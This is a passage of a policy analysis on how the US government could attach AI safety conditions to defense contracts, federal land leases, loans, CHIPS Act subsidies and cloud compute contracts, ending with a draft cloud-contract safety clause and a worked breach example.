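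Anthropic knew the likely consequences when it refused, because Hegseth had stated them two days earlier. In terms of the earlier model, the chance of punishment (p) was close to one and the loss from exclusion (L) was very large. The company told the court that giving up its essential limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". It may also have expected a court to reduce the penalty, as Lin soon did.

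The Pentagon had gained more through ordinary bargaining than it did through the ultimatum. Anthropic had already given up most of its restrictions, which suggests that, to win federal business, a large developer may give up terms it considers less important. Its refusal to give up the last two is weak evidence about how it would respond to a safety condition, since a company that already tests its models would lose little by promising to do so. But a developer that objected just as strongly to outside testing might also accept a large loss to avoid it.

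### How exclusion spread through contractors

The government's lawyers described the designation under the 2010 law much more narrowly than Hegseth had described his ban. They told Lin that contractors could still use Claude for commercial work and for other federal agencies, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The designation would not even stop a contractor from using Claude under a general license to write software for a military system.

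Contractors had good reasons to do more than the rules required. Trade groups told Lin that their members had already built Anthropic-assisted work into their products and did not know which requirements applied. After the September ruling, attorneys at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, as Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports.

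That caution can make financial sense even when the legal risk is small. Suppose a contractor earns $5 million a year in profit from defense work, and replacing Claude with a rival's model would cost it $50,000. If keeping Claude creates more than a 1 percent chance of losing the defense work, the contractor has a financial reason to switch, whether or not it agrees with the Pentagon or believes that Claude is dangerous.

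The same calculation could make a safety condition more effective. If agencies refused to buy products built on untested models, many contractors would drop an untested model as long as a tested one was nearly as good. They might also drop models that met the rule but seemed politically risky. Clear limits on which uses a condition covers, which Hegseth's post lacked, would reduce that problem.

### What rivals agreed to

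Hegseth's January directive required the "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon AI contract, so Anthropic's competitors faced the same demand. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon as the department's relationship with Anthropic collapsed. In a February 27 internal memo that the press later published, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed to as "safety theater".

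Amodei was describing a competitor on the day he lost a major customer, so his opinion is poor evidence of how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. That OpenAI had a safety layer suggests that "any lawful use" left some room for technical safeguards. But if OpenAI could use that layer to block a military request, the Pentagon would have the same reason to worry about a supplier's control as it had with Anthropic. Under Katsas's reading of the 2018 law, the Pentagon could designate OpenAI too, even if OpenAI had signed the contract term.

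Competition also gave the Pentagon much of its leverage. Hegseth could threaten to exclude Anthropic because he expected other developers to supply similar models. If they had all insisted on the same two bans, he would have had to accept the bans, use weaker models, or try to compel a company to cooperate. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic, but it did not bind their employers.

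### Who decides what the condition is for

FHA never suspended a builder under its agreements with the states, while Hegseth acted against a major AI developer within hours of his deadline. The government can impose a severe penalty quickly when its leaders want to, but they may not want to do so for safety. The Pentagon was pressing for fewer restrictions, much as FHA had once used its insurance to encourage racial covenants.

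Federal agencies can also give a developer conflicting incentives. GSA's clause requires contractors to report changes that weaken a model's guardrails, while the Pentagon treated restrictions built into Claude as part of the risk. A developer could make separate versions for civilian and military customers, as Anthropic already did to some extent, but it would then have to test both, and an agency that bought one would learn little about the other.

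The dispute was over limits on how the models could be used. Neither side objected to testing models for dangerous capabilities or protecting their weights. But testing is useful partly because a developer can act on the results, for example by training a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon. If agencies can exclude a developer from defense work because of that refusal, a condition that requires only testing gives the developer little protection. Congress could let agencies reject a restricted model but bar them from penalizing the developer's other business because of the restriction.

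## Federal land, credit and computing for AI developers

The federal government also helps companies build the data centers and power plants that AI depends on. This support resembles FHA insurance more than a purchase does, because it can lower the cost of the compute a developer uses for all its work. Conditions on this support could therefore cover models the government never buys. In January 2025 President Biden planned such conditions for leases of federal land, but President Trump revoked the plan six months later, before anyone had signed a lease.

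### Biden's order on federal sites

Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (White House, 2025), six days before he left office. He told the Defense and Energy departments to each look for at least three sites that companies could lease for "frontier AI data centers", meaning ones that could produce a model about as good as the best of its time. The departments were to choose the companies by June 30, 2025, and the data centers were to run at full capacity by the end of 2027.

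The leases were not a subsidy. Companies had to pay market rent and every other cost, including the government's environmental reviews. They would gain large sites near high-voltage power lines and, if the plan worked, quick permits. In return, the departments were to write these terms into the leases as far as the law and national security allowed:

| Subject | Lease term |
|---|---|
| Security | Follow federal standards for protecting the site and what is on it, including model weights |
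| Model evaluation | Sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute to help assess models for national security and other significant risks |
| Government use | Join in recurring national security assessments and offer models to the government on terms no worse than market rates |
| Investors | Report outside capital and limit the role of investors the departments objected to |
| Electricity | Obtain enough new clean power to match the data center's use hour by hour |
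| Small firms | Plan to offer spare computing to startups on equal terms |

Evaluations by the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department office that later became CAISI, would have covered any model "developed, acquired, modified, run, or stored at the site". If a developer trained a model on federal land and sold it to everyone, the government could have evaluated that model and not just a federal version. The term would also have covered a model the developer kept for its own use, which GSA's purchasing clause does not cover. But a developer with several data centers could have kept its riskiest models on private land.

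Biden's order set no standard for a model to meet in its evaluation and did not delay the release of a model that did badly. The evaluation term bound whoever owned or operated the data center, but the order allowed the owner, the operator and the AI developer to be different firms. A property company could have signed the agreement and rented the building to a developer that had made no commitments. To bind the developer, the departments would have needed a flow-down clause requiring the property company to impose the same term on its tenant.

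### The terms that replaced it

Trump revoked Biden's order on July 23, 2025, in the White House's *Executive Order on Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), criticized "pages of DEI and climate requirements". Biden's order did contain detailed terms on clean power and labor, but revoking all of it also removed security and evaluation terms that had nothing to do with DEI or climate. Combining those terms with ones Trump's party opposed probably made them more likely to be revoked, though he had already revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day in office.

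Trump told the Commerce Department to arrange financial support for large data centers and related projects. The support could include loans, guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements, which are promises to buy what a project produces. A data center qualified if it needed more than 100 megawatts of new power.

The Energy Department looked for companies to build on its own land. Its *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) set the terms for Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Bidders had to be American companies with majority domestic ownership, disclose the foreign ties of everyone in the project, and submit a plan for cyber, physical and supply chain security. The department would review security throughout the lease. It could demand further measures, and it could end the lease if a serious risk remained.

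Like GSA, the department can act on its own evidence. A security plan could also cover the theft of model weights, but neither the lease requirements nor the factors for judging proposals mention testing models for dangerous capabilities. The security plan was one of 17 parts of the project plan, which was among the least important of the five factors. The bidder's finances and what it would pay the government together counted for more than the other three.

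The department could add a testing term fairly easily. It reserved the right to impose requirements that make a lease consistent with its policies, so it could adopt a policy on frontier models and apply it to new leases. It must also approve subleases in writing, so it could impose the same term on a developer that rents space from the leaseholder.

Other federal landlords set similar terms. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) told clients that the department would provide no funding for projects at its Idaho site and expected rent mainly in cash. Army leases can last up to 50 years, according to Perkins Coie's *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026). They require environmental reviews, allow government inspections and oblige the company to restore the land when the lease ends. If the Army signed a 50-year lease in 2026 without a testing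 term or the right to add one, it might need the company's consent to introduce testing at any time before 2076.

By late August 2026, the Energy Department's main projects had reached these stages:

| Site | Company developing the data center | Planned size | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy, owned by SoftBank | 10 gigawatts | Department working to complete the lease |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield | 1.8 gigawatts | Department working to complete the lease |
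| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | 1 gigawatt | Chosen in July to negotiate a lease |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None | | Proposals turned down for now |

Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that the Department of Energy's only stated reason for turning down the Oak Ridge proposals was to focus its resources on Ohio and Kentucky. The National Nuclear Security Administration cautions in *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (2026) that Amentum's selection is not a final award and that any lease must still pass safety and security evaluations.

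The government's announcements have emphasized electricity. The energy company NextEra plans 2 gigawatts of gas generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of battery storage for the Paducah campus, more than the campus needs, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). The surplus would go to the regional grid. SB Energy made a similar commitment in Ohio (Department of Energy fact sheet, 2026). Companies evidently want federal sites enough to make some promises in return, but this one probably cost them little, because they needed new power plants anyway and can sell the extra electricity.

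None of the companies in the table is a frontier developer, although SoftBank is a major investor in OpenAI. A safety condition would therefore have to pass through the leaseholder to its tenants. It would also take effect slowly at Paducah, where the builders expect to finish in 2031.

### Federal loans for power plants

The Energy Department's loan office offers terms much like FHA's. It can lend up to 80 percent of a project's eligible costs for up to 30 years, with no maximum loan size. It finances energy projects and manufacturing, but not the chips inside a data center.

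In February 2026 the office completed a $26.5 billion loan package for Georgia Power and Alabama Power. The Department of Energy's *Powering America's AI Future* presents the package as support for data centers and their power supply. The department expects the loans to add more than 16 gigawatts to the grid and save customers $7 billion.

The $7 billion roughly indicates the government's leverage. If it measures how much more the utilities would have paid private lenders, it is the extra cost of their substitute (S in the earlier model), and they would borrow privately rather than accept a condition that cost them more. The utilities themselves would lose less than $7 billion by borrowing privately, since regulated utilities usually pass borrowing costs on to customers.

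A utility is also a poor intermediary for a safety condition. It sells power to a data center, whose owner may rent computing to a developer. The utility has no expertise in judging models, and most of its customers have nothing to do with AI.

The government has also helped arrange foreign money for the Ohio site. A trade and investment agreement with Japan provides for $33.3 billion in Japanese funding for the gas plant, according to w.media's *U.S. DoE and DoC partner with SoftBank and AEP* (2026). This comes closer to financing a particular AI campus than the utility loans do, but the money is still for electricity, and a developer could use the campus without being a party to the agreement.

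### The argument over a backstop for OpenAI

In early November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that a government "backstop" could help attract financing for the company's planned infrastructure, an arrangement much closer to FHA insurance. The infrastructure would cost more than $1 trillion, and lenders could not be sure how long AI data centers would stay useful. Friar said federal guarantees would "really drop the cost of the financing", as quoted in AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025).

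If a developer defaulted, its data center might sell for less than the developer owed. FHA insurance protected home lenders from the same risk. But a well-kept house can last for generations, while AI chips may lose much of their value in a few years. A federal guarantee on 30-year loans for chips would leave taxpayers backing the debt long after the chips were obsolete.

Friar withdrew the suggestion after public criticism. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company did not "have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers", according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) reports that unnamed officials said the next day that a backstop was not under consideration.

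In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the White House about any plans to support AI companies with public money and noted that OpenAI had also sought wider tax incentives. In January 2026 she accepted that loan guarantees can be useful for critical industries but objected to any that ask taxpayers "to shoulder the risks while enriching company executives and investors" (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). That principle could lead to limits on executive pay or a public share of profits, but it would not by itself require developers to test their models.

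Matthew Scherer argues against any rescue of AI companies in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a 2026 report from the Open Markets Institute, an antimonopoly group. He expects the companies to say that they are too important to fail and that their collapse would spread through the economy. He answers that the industry is not strategically important and that technology companies are not like banks, whose failures can bring down other banks. He also thinks that rescues encourage companies to take more risks and that the government could handle the effects of a crash in other ways.

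His point about encouraging risk is strong, but the claim that AI lacks strategic importance is much weaker, because the Pentagon had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to keep its access to Claude. Officials who value a developer's models that much may well want to save the company. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote soon after the backstop dispute that a reversal in AI investment "would risk recession".

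If the government offers loan guarantees, it will need a penalty that falls on the developer. Lenders to AI developers would want the same certainty as FHA's lenders, and canceling a guarantee after a failed safety test would punish them instead of the developer. The government could instead release the loan in stages, charge the developer a higher fee after a breach, or take some of the developer's shares.

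### Conduct conditions in the CHIPS Act

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 attached conditions on companies' conduct to a large technology subsidy. Congress provided $39 billion to support chip factories in the United States, plus a tax credit for 25 percent of the investment, which it later raised to 35 percent.

A company that took a grant had to agree not to significantly expand advanced chipmaking in China or other countries of concern for ten years. It also could not do certain joint research with foreign entities of concern or license sensitive technology to them. If it broke either rule, the Commerce Department could recover the whole grant. Companies could not spend grant money on dividends or share buybacks. Those seeking more than $150 million had to plan for workers' child care and share part of any profits that far exceeded their forecasts.

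The restriction on China applied to the whole company, even if the grant paid for only one factory in Ohio. It resembled the company-wide safety clause discussed earlier, except that Congress wrote it into law. A similar law could require any developer that accepts federal financing to test all its models.

Commerce paid the grants in stages, as companies met construction and production targets. This made enforcement easier than it was for FHA, since an agency can withhold the next payment without going to court to recover earlier ones. When Samsung scaled back its plans in Texas, Commerce cut the company's proposed grant from $6.4 billion to about $4.75 billion.

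The government also relaxed some requirements. In October 2024 Congress exempted many of the subsidized factories from federal environmental review, after companies had warned that the reviews would delay construction. In August 2025 the Trump administration renegotiated its support for Intel, the largest recipient. Intel had won a grant of up to $7.86 billion and received $2.2 billion of it. The administration exchanged the remaining $5.7 billion, and $3.2 billion from a related defense program, for about 10 percent of the company. Intel said the deal also ended the profit-sharing and recovery terms on the $2.2 billion it had already received.

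Scherer's report uses a definition by the legal scholar Cheryl Block, who counts relief from legal obligations as a hidden form of bailout. Ending Intel's recovery terms fits that definition. Intel was struggling, and the government wanted an American company to keep making advanced chips. Enforcing the terms strictly might have damaged the business that the subsidy was supposed to save.

The administration did obtain one useful new condition. It received warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, for another 5 percent of Intel, and it can use them only if Intel's stake in its chipmaking business falls below 51 percent. The government can then buy the shares without having to cancel a grant or recover money. A guarantee for an AI developer could include warrants that take effect if the company releases a model without the agreed tests. Officials would still have to show that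 the tests were not done properly, which is harder than checking who owns a factory. The government would also own shares whose value might fall if it enforced the condition.

### Public computing for research

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers and teachers free access to government supercomputers and to computing and models contributed by companies. The National Science Foundation started it as a pilot in January 2024. Applicants describe their projects, and reviewers decide who gets time. In 2023, a federal task force estimated that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years, but in 2025 the foundation offered at most $35 million over five years for a center to run NAIRR.

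A university team without money for commercial computing may have no real alternative to NAIRR. The foundation could probably make such a team follow almost any reasonable safety rule. But NAIRR projects use far less compute than a frontier model needs, so the rule would not affect the developers whose models pose the greatest risks.

Frontier developers take part in the Genesis Mission, which Trump started in November 2025. Under the program, the Energy Department is to combine its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI models on a shared research platform. Trump told the department to vet users and set rules for outside partners on cybersecurity, access to data and ownership of discoveries. In December the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

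The department needs these companies at least as much as they need the platform. It wants their models and chips for its laboratories, and the companies gain scientific data, expert collaborators and a prominent customer. The department could ask partners to let its scientists test models for dangerous knowledge of nuclear weapons or biology, which would also serve its own security. If it demanded much more, a developer could leave the program and keep training models on its own compute.

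### Federal support compared with private spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, by figures that Fortune reported in October. That total includes some warehouses and other unrelated assets, and it leaves out OpenAI and many other companies. It still gives a sense of scale:

| Federal program | Size | Main conditions | Share of $740 billion |
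|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department sites | 12.8 gigawatts planned, mostly with private money | Security, ownership, power supply | No comparable federal sum |
| Loans to Georgia Power and Alabama Power | $26.5 billion | Loan and energy project terms | 3.6% |
| CHIPS Act factory support | $39 billion | China limits, construction targets, profit sharing | 5.3% |
| Genesis Mission, first awards | About $320 million | User vetting, data and security rules | 0.04% |
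| NAIRR, full version as proposed | About $433 million a year | Research use, approval of each project | 0.06% |

The loans and factory support look too large in this comparison, because the government pays them out over several years and the private spending covers only one. Neither goes to a frontier developer for its own data centers. Paducah alone is to receive more than $100 billion of private investment, over twice the entire CHIPS factory budget.

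No frontier developer appears to depend on any of these programs the way builders like William Levitt depended on FHA insurance. A developer that refused a condition on a federal site could build on private land instead, mainly at the risk of a longer wait for power and permits. Where electricity is scarce, a year's delay could cost far more than a safety test. Federal land with a ready power connection may therefore give the government more leverage than its modest cost suggests.

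Developers can also raise money by selling shares. The Open Markets Institute put OpenAI's value at $840 billion in early 2026. At that price, OpenAI could raise $42 billion by selling a 5 percent stake, which is more than Congress provided for all the CHIPS Act factories. As long as investors pay such prices, a federal guarantee is useful to developers but not necessary, so the government can't ask for much in return.

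### What a credit crunch would change

A sharp fall in private lending would make federal credit much more valuable. Suppose a developer wants to borrow $80 billion for a campus. Private lenders charge 8 percent, and a federal guarantee would reduce that to 6 percent, saving $1.6 billion in the first year. The developer would refuse a safety condition that cost it $2 billion a year. If private lenders raised their rate to 12 percent and the guaranteed rate stayed at 6 percent, the guarantee would save $4.8 billion, and the developer would accept the same condition. If nobody would lend without a guarantee, the developer could lose the project by refusing.

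This is close to the situation in 1934, when private mortgage lending had collapsed and Congress created the FHA. Share prices would probably fall in the same crisis, so developers could not easily sell shares to replace the loans. But if demand for AI also fell and left data centers half empty, a developer could rent computing cheaply and would have less need of a guarantee to build its own.

The crisis would affect some developers more than others. OpenAI and Anthropic rely heavily on outside investors, while Google and Meta earn large profits from advertising. A condition on rescue money might bind only the weaker companies, which would then bear costs that their richer rivals avoided. Recipients would also try to leave the program early. In 2009 several large American banks hurried to repay their rescue money, partly to escape limits on executive pay.

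Officials would be under great pressure to act fast and keep the companies in business. Like the FHA with large builders, they might agree to a condition and then hesitate to enforce it. They would have the most leverage before signing the guarantee, but little time to work out which tests to require. Congress could settle the terms in advance, as it did with the CHIPS Act's limits on expansion in China, which were in the law before the first companies applied for grants.

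## Safety terms in cloud contracts with AI developers

Frontier developers get most of their compute through private deals, without using federal land or credit. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of theirs from a few cloud providers that also sell computing to the government. A safety condition in those rental contracts could cover a developer's whole business, including models it keeps for internal use. But the cloud providers would have to enforce the condition against developers that pay them billions.

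### What a cloud provider can see

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that cloud providers act as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers, much as banks do under the rules against money laundering. Providers would have four roles:

| Role | What the provider can do now | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Secure systems | Protect buildings, hardware and networks well enough to stop most opportunistic attackers | Stop expert hackers backed by a government, or secure the developer's own staff and accounts |
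| Keep records | Record who the customer is, what it pays and how many chips it uses for how long | Be sure who is behind a carefully built false identity |
| Verify compliance | Estimate the size and general type of a large computing job | See which data the developer used or whether it ran a safety test |
| Restrict violators | Cut off or limit a customer's account | Block one particular model while leaving the rest of the account alone |

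Providers already keep many of these records to bill customers and maintain their equipment. A customer can give a false name, but it can hardly hide how many chips it has rented. The provider can use that number to estimate the most computing the customer could have done:

operations = chips × peak speed × average utilization × time

Suppose a developer rents 40,000 chips for 60 days. Each chip can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second but runs at 40 percent of that speed on average. The total is about 8.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer could have used them to train one model or several, so the figure is an upper limit for any single model.

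The provider can learn more from how the chips behave. A large training run typically keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy and exchanging data with each other, with little traffic to the internet. In one research dataset, software that looked for such patterns distinguished ten types of AI model with 95 percent accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that real data centers are more varied and that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high.

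A calculation supports the warning. If 20 of 10,000 computing jobs are frontier training runs and the software misclassifies 5 percent of each group, it will flag 19 of the 20 runs and 499 other jobs. Providers could avoid most of these false alarms by checking only customers with very large clusters, asking them to declare what they are doing, and investigating when the data do not match the declaration. A developer could disguise a training run, but that would make the run less efficient and could add millions of dollars to its cost.

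The provider cannot tell whether the developer tested its model, because providers do not normally look at customers' code or data. A technique called confidential computing may eventually help by having the chip certify that a given program ran on a given model and produced a given score, without revealing anything else. But a developer could get a valid certificate for a test that was too easy or made little effort to bring out the model's dangerous abilities, so someone with expertise and access to the developer would still have to judge the test.

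### Federal rules on cloud customers

The federal government has worked on rules for cloud customers since at least January 2024, mainly to keep foreign adversaries from using American compute. That month, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed that American providers and their foreign resellers verify the identity of every foreign customer. Providers would also have to report foreign customers' transactions that could result in the training of certain large AI models, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024). BIS compared this to "Know Your Customer" rules in other industries.

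BIS let the commerce secretary define which models were large enough to be reported, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*. Providers would not have had to report training by American developers. Those developers had to report their own large training runs under President Biden's main AI order, which has since been revoked. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the proposed rule as not enacted when its editors collected a copy in March 2025.

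Congress then took up remote access to advanced chips. American export controls restricted the sale of these chips to China, but BIS did not treat renting them out through the cloud as an export. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require licenses for remote access. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026 (Crowell & Moring, 2026). Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version in December (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025), but IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that it defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. The bill was still moving through Congress on July 30 (Freshfields, *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?*, 2026).

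A weaker House bill, the Cloud Security Act, followed in June. It would let providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries (IANS, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted without waiting for either bill. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Data centers already serving such companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

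The rule bases its threshold on the computing capacity available to those customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach. At 40 percent utilization, those chips would perform only about 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 90 days. The rule also combines the capacity of linked data centers, making it harder to stay below the threshold by splitting the work.

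This condition on compute works like a condition on funding, since a data center operator that wants American chips has to limit whom it serves. But the limits concern who the customer is, and neither the rule nor the bills would require an American developer to test a model.

### What the contracts say about safety

Providers' standard terms let them suspend a customer for causing harm. Amazon's customer agreement lets the company suspend service as soon as it gives notice if a customer's use poses a security risk to anyone or breaches the agreement. The company's acceptable use policy forbids breaking into other people's systems and encouraging violence or terrorism. If a developer's model attacked another company from Amazon's data centers, Amazon would have grounds to act. But the policy does not require the developer to test the model beforehand.

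The largest developers negotiate their own contracts, and the companies have not published them in full. Their announcements mostly cover money, chips and delivery dates. One exception is the agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025, which required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had built artificial general intelligence. The provision affected Microsoft's commercial rights and was not a safety rule, but it shows that a developer and its provider can agree to let outsiders judge a model.

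### Who depends on whom

The frontier developers differ greatly in how much they rent. These were their main arrangements in late 2025 and early 2026:

| Developer | Own data centers | Main outside providers | Providers' other interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Extensive, with chips of its own design | Few | |
| Meta | Extensive | Google, CoreWeave | Google is a rival |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Main site in Memphis | | |
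| OpenAI | Mostly planned, with partners | Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, CoreWeave, Google | Microsoft and Amazon are investors; Google is a rival |
| Anthropic | Planned in Texas and New York | Amazon, Google, Microsoft | All three are investors and sell competing models |

A condition in cloud contracts would therefore affect OpenAI and Anthropic far more than Google, which is its own provider and has no outside company that could suspend its service. Heim and colleagues argue that compute a company supplies to itself should count the same as rented compute. They suggest inspections and whistleblower protections in such cases, because a company has little reason to report itself.

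OpenAI's deals with four cloud providers, announced or reported between March 2025 and February 2026, came to about $710 billion over periods of different lengths. Oracle had about 42 percent, Microsoft 35 percent, Amazon 19 percent and CoreWeave 3 percent. If only Amazon enforced a safety condition, OpenAI could move its next training run to another provider. But if Oracle and Microsoft both enforced it, OpenAI would have trouble replacing them, because few other companies can supply clusters of that size and most of their capacity is already taken.

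Cloud providers also depend on their largest customers. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45 percent of its $625 billion in contracted future cloud and software revenue. OpenAI's reported $300 billion deal with Oracle equaled about two-thirds of the contracted revenue Oracle disclosed in September 2025. CoreWeave got 62 percent of its 2024 revenue from Microsoft.

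Those figures matter because the provider is also subject to the condition and would lose money by complying. Suppose a provider earns $500 million a year in profit from federal contracts and $3 billion from one developer. It would not drop that developer to keep its federal contracts. It might agree to suspend the developer for two weeks, at a cost of about $115 million, if it believed there was at least a one in four chance that the government would catch it refusing and exclude it from federal contracts.

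A cloud provider that has invested in a developer would lose revenue and some of the value of its investment by suspending it. A provider that sells a competing model might be too eager to suspend the developer, or might use safety checks to learn about its work. Anthropic's three main providers have invested in Anthropic and sell competing models, so none of them should decide whether it has broken a safety rule.

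### Getting a federal condition into the contracts

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle are all federal contractors, but a flow-down clause in their federal contracts would probably not bind developers that rent their chips. A developer that rents Amazon's chips to train its own model is Amazon's customer, not its supplier, and is probably too remote from the federal work, like the insurer in *Liberty Mutual*. A clause limited to models that the providers supply to the government would leave out the same private uses as GSA's clause.

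A broad order to contractors could do far more damage. Secretary Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic, taken literally, would have cut the company off from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply most of its compute. But Judge Lin blocked the ban, and *NRA v. Vullo* also limits officials' use of such pressure to punish speech.

Heim and colleagues conclude that a full system of oversight would probably need new legislation. The emergency powers behind the 2024 proposal apply to dealings with foreigners. The Defense Production Act lets the government demand some information from American companies but does not set up ongoing checks.

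Congress could refuse federal cloud contracts to providers whose contracts with AI developers lacked a safety clause, or it could require the clause of every large provider. Requiring it would be better, because a provider that earned more from one developer than from the government could refuse a funding condition. The requirement would also bind a company like CoreWeave even if that company sold little to the government. Congress would have to name an agency and tell it to act, since bank regulators in 1961 declined to use their general powers over insured banks to stop discrimination in lending.

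### A model clause

The draft below assumes that Congress has passed such a law and extended the same duties to developers that own their data centers.

| Part | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Trigger | This clause applies to a developer that spends at least $500 million a year on compute from all sources, or whose model an approved evaluator finds as capable as the best public models of a year earlier. |
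| Duties | The developer will test each new model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it or using it widely in its own work. It will protect model weights to a published standard and report serious incidents within 72 hours. |
| Outside audit | Twice a year, an approved auditor with no financial stake in the developer or its providers will check compliance. The auditor will have the same access as the developer's own risk staff and will give the agency its full report. |
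| Notice | The agency will send the developer its evidence of a breach and allow 10 days for a reply. |
| Sanctions | If the agency confirms the breach, providers will supply no new training capacity. After 30 days they will switch off a quarter of the existing training capacity, and after 60 days all of it. The developer will keep paying for it. |
| Appeal | An independent panel will rule within 15 days. Only the freeze on new capacity will apply in the meantime, unless the agency shows an immediate danger. |

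The agency decides whether the developer has broken the rules, so the provider only has to control access to its chips. The provider loses little money by obeying because the developer keeps paying. The sanctions apply to training capacity because the provider cannot pick out a single model, and shutting down the whole account would also cut off hospitals and businesses that use the developer's older models. The clause does not forbid the release of a model that fails its tests. Such a ban would raise the speech question discussed earlier.

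The audit term requires a full report because developers may want to hide a great deal. Anthropic let METR, an independent evaluator, study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That is a fair reason to keep evidence from the public, but not from a regulator that can protect trade secrets.

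At least one developer would probably accept the access term. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organizations in the company, with access similar to its internal risk teams'. They would verify safety practices and report incidents. However, a voluntary plan gives the evaluators no power over the company's compute.

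### One breach under the clause

Suppose a developer rents training capacity for $250 million a month, split equally among three providers. It skips its weapons tests to start using a new model in its own research three weeks sooner, which is worth $90 million to it.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer starts using the untested model |
| 20 | The auditor finds no test records and tells the agency |
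| 22 | The agency sends notice |
| 32 | The developer replies that its tests of the previous model were enough |
| 37 | The agency rejects the reply, and providers freeze new training capacity |
| 40 | The developer appeals |
| 55 | The panel upholds the agency's decision |
| 67 | Providers switch off a quarter of the training capacity |
| 85 | The auditor confirms that the developer has completed the tests, and the capacity returns |

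The developer paid $37.5 million for a quarter of its training chips to sit idle for 18 days. If it had a 50% chance of being caught, the expected penalty was about $19 million, much less than the $90 million it gained. It also used an untested model for almost three months. The draft has the same flaw as FHA's agreements with the states, because a violator can wait until it loses its case and then comply.

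The clause therefore needs a penalty that late compliance does not cancel. For each day that a developer uses an untested model, providers could switch off all its training capacity for one day, up to a maximum of 30. In this case the developer would lose 30 days of training. The result depends on how many of the providers take part:

| Providers that apply the penalty | Idle capacity paid for | Expected penalty if p = 0.5 | Enough to outweigh $90 million? |
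|---|---|---|---|
| All three | $250 million | $125 million | Yes |
| Two | $167 million | $83 million | No |
| One | $83 million | $42 million | No |

These figures leave out the cost of finishing the next model late, which could be much larger than the rent. On the other hand, the developer might move some training onto chips that normally serve its users. The provider could detect a large shift, but only if it watched for one.

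### Smaller training runs

Many proposed rules for frontier models, including the FRONTIER Act, apply only to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that some used considerably less. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes the later stages of training. One reply points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded the threshold.

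Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> since June and expects it to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. A lower threshold would help for a while, but if better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, developers would make up for a tenfold reduction in the threshold in about two years.

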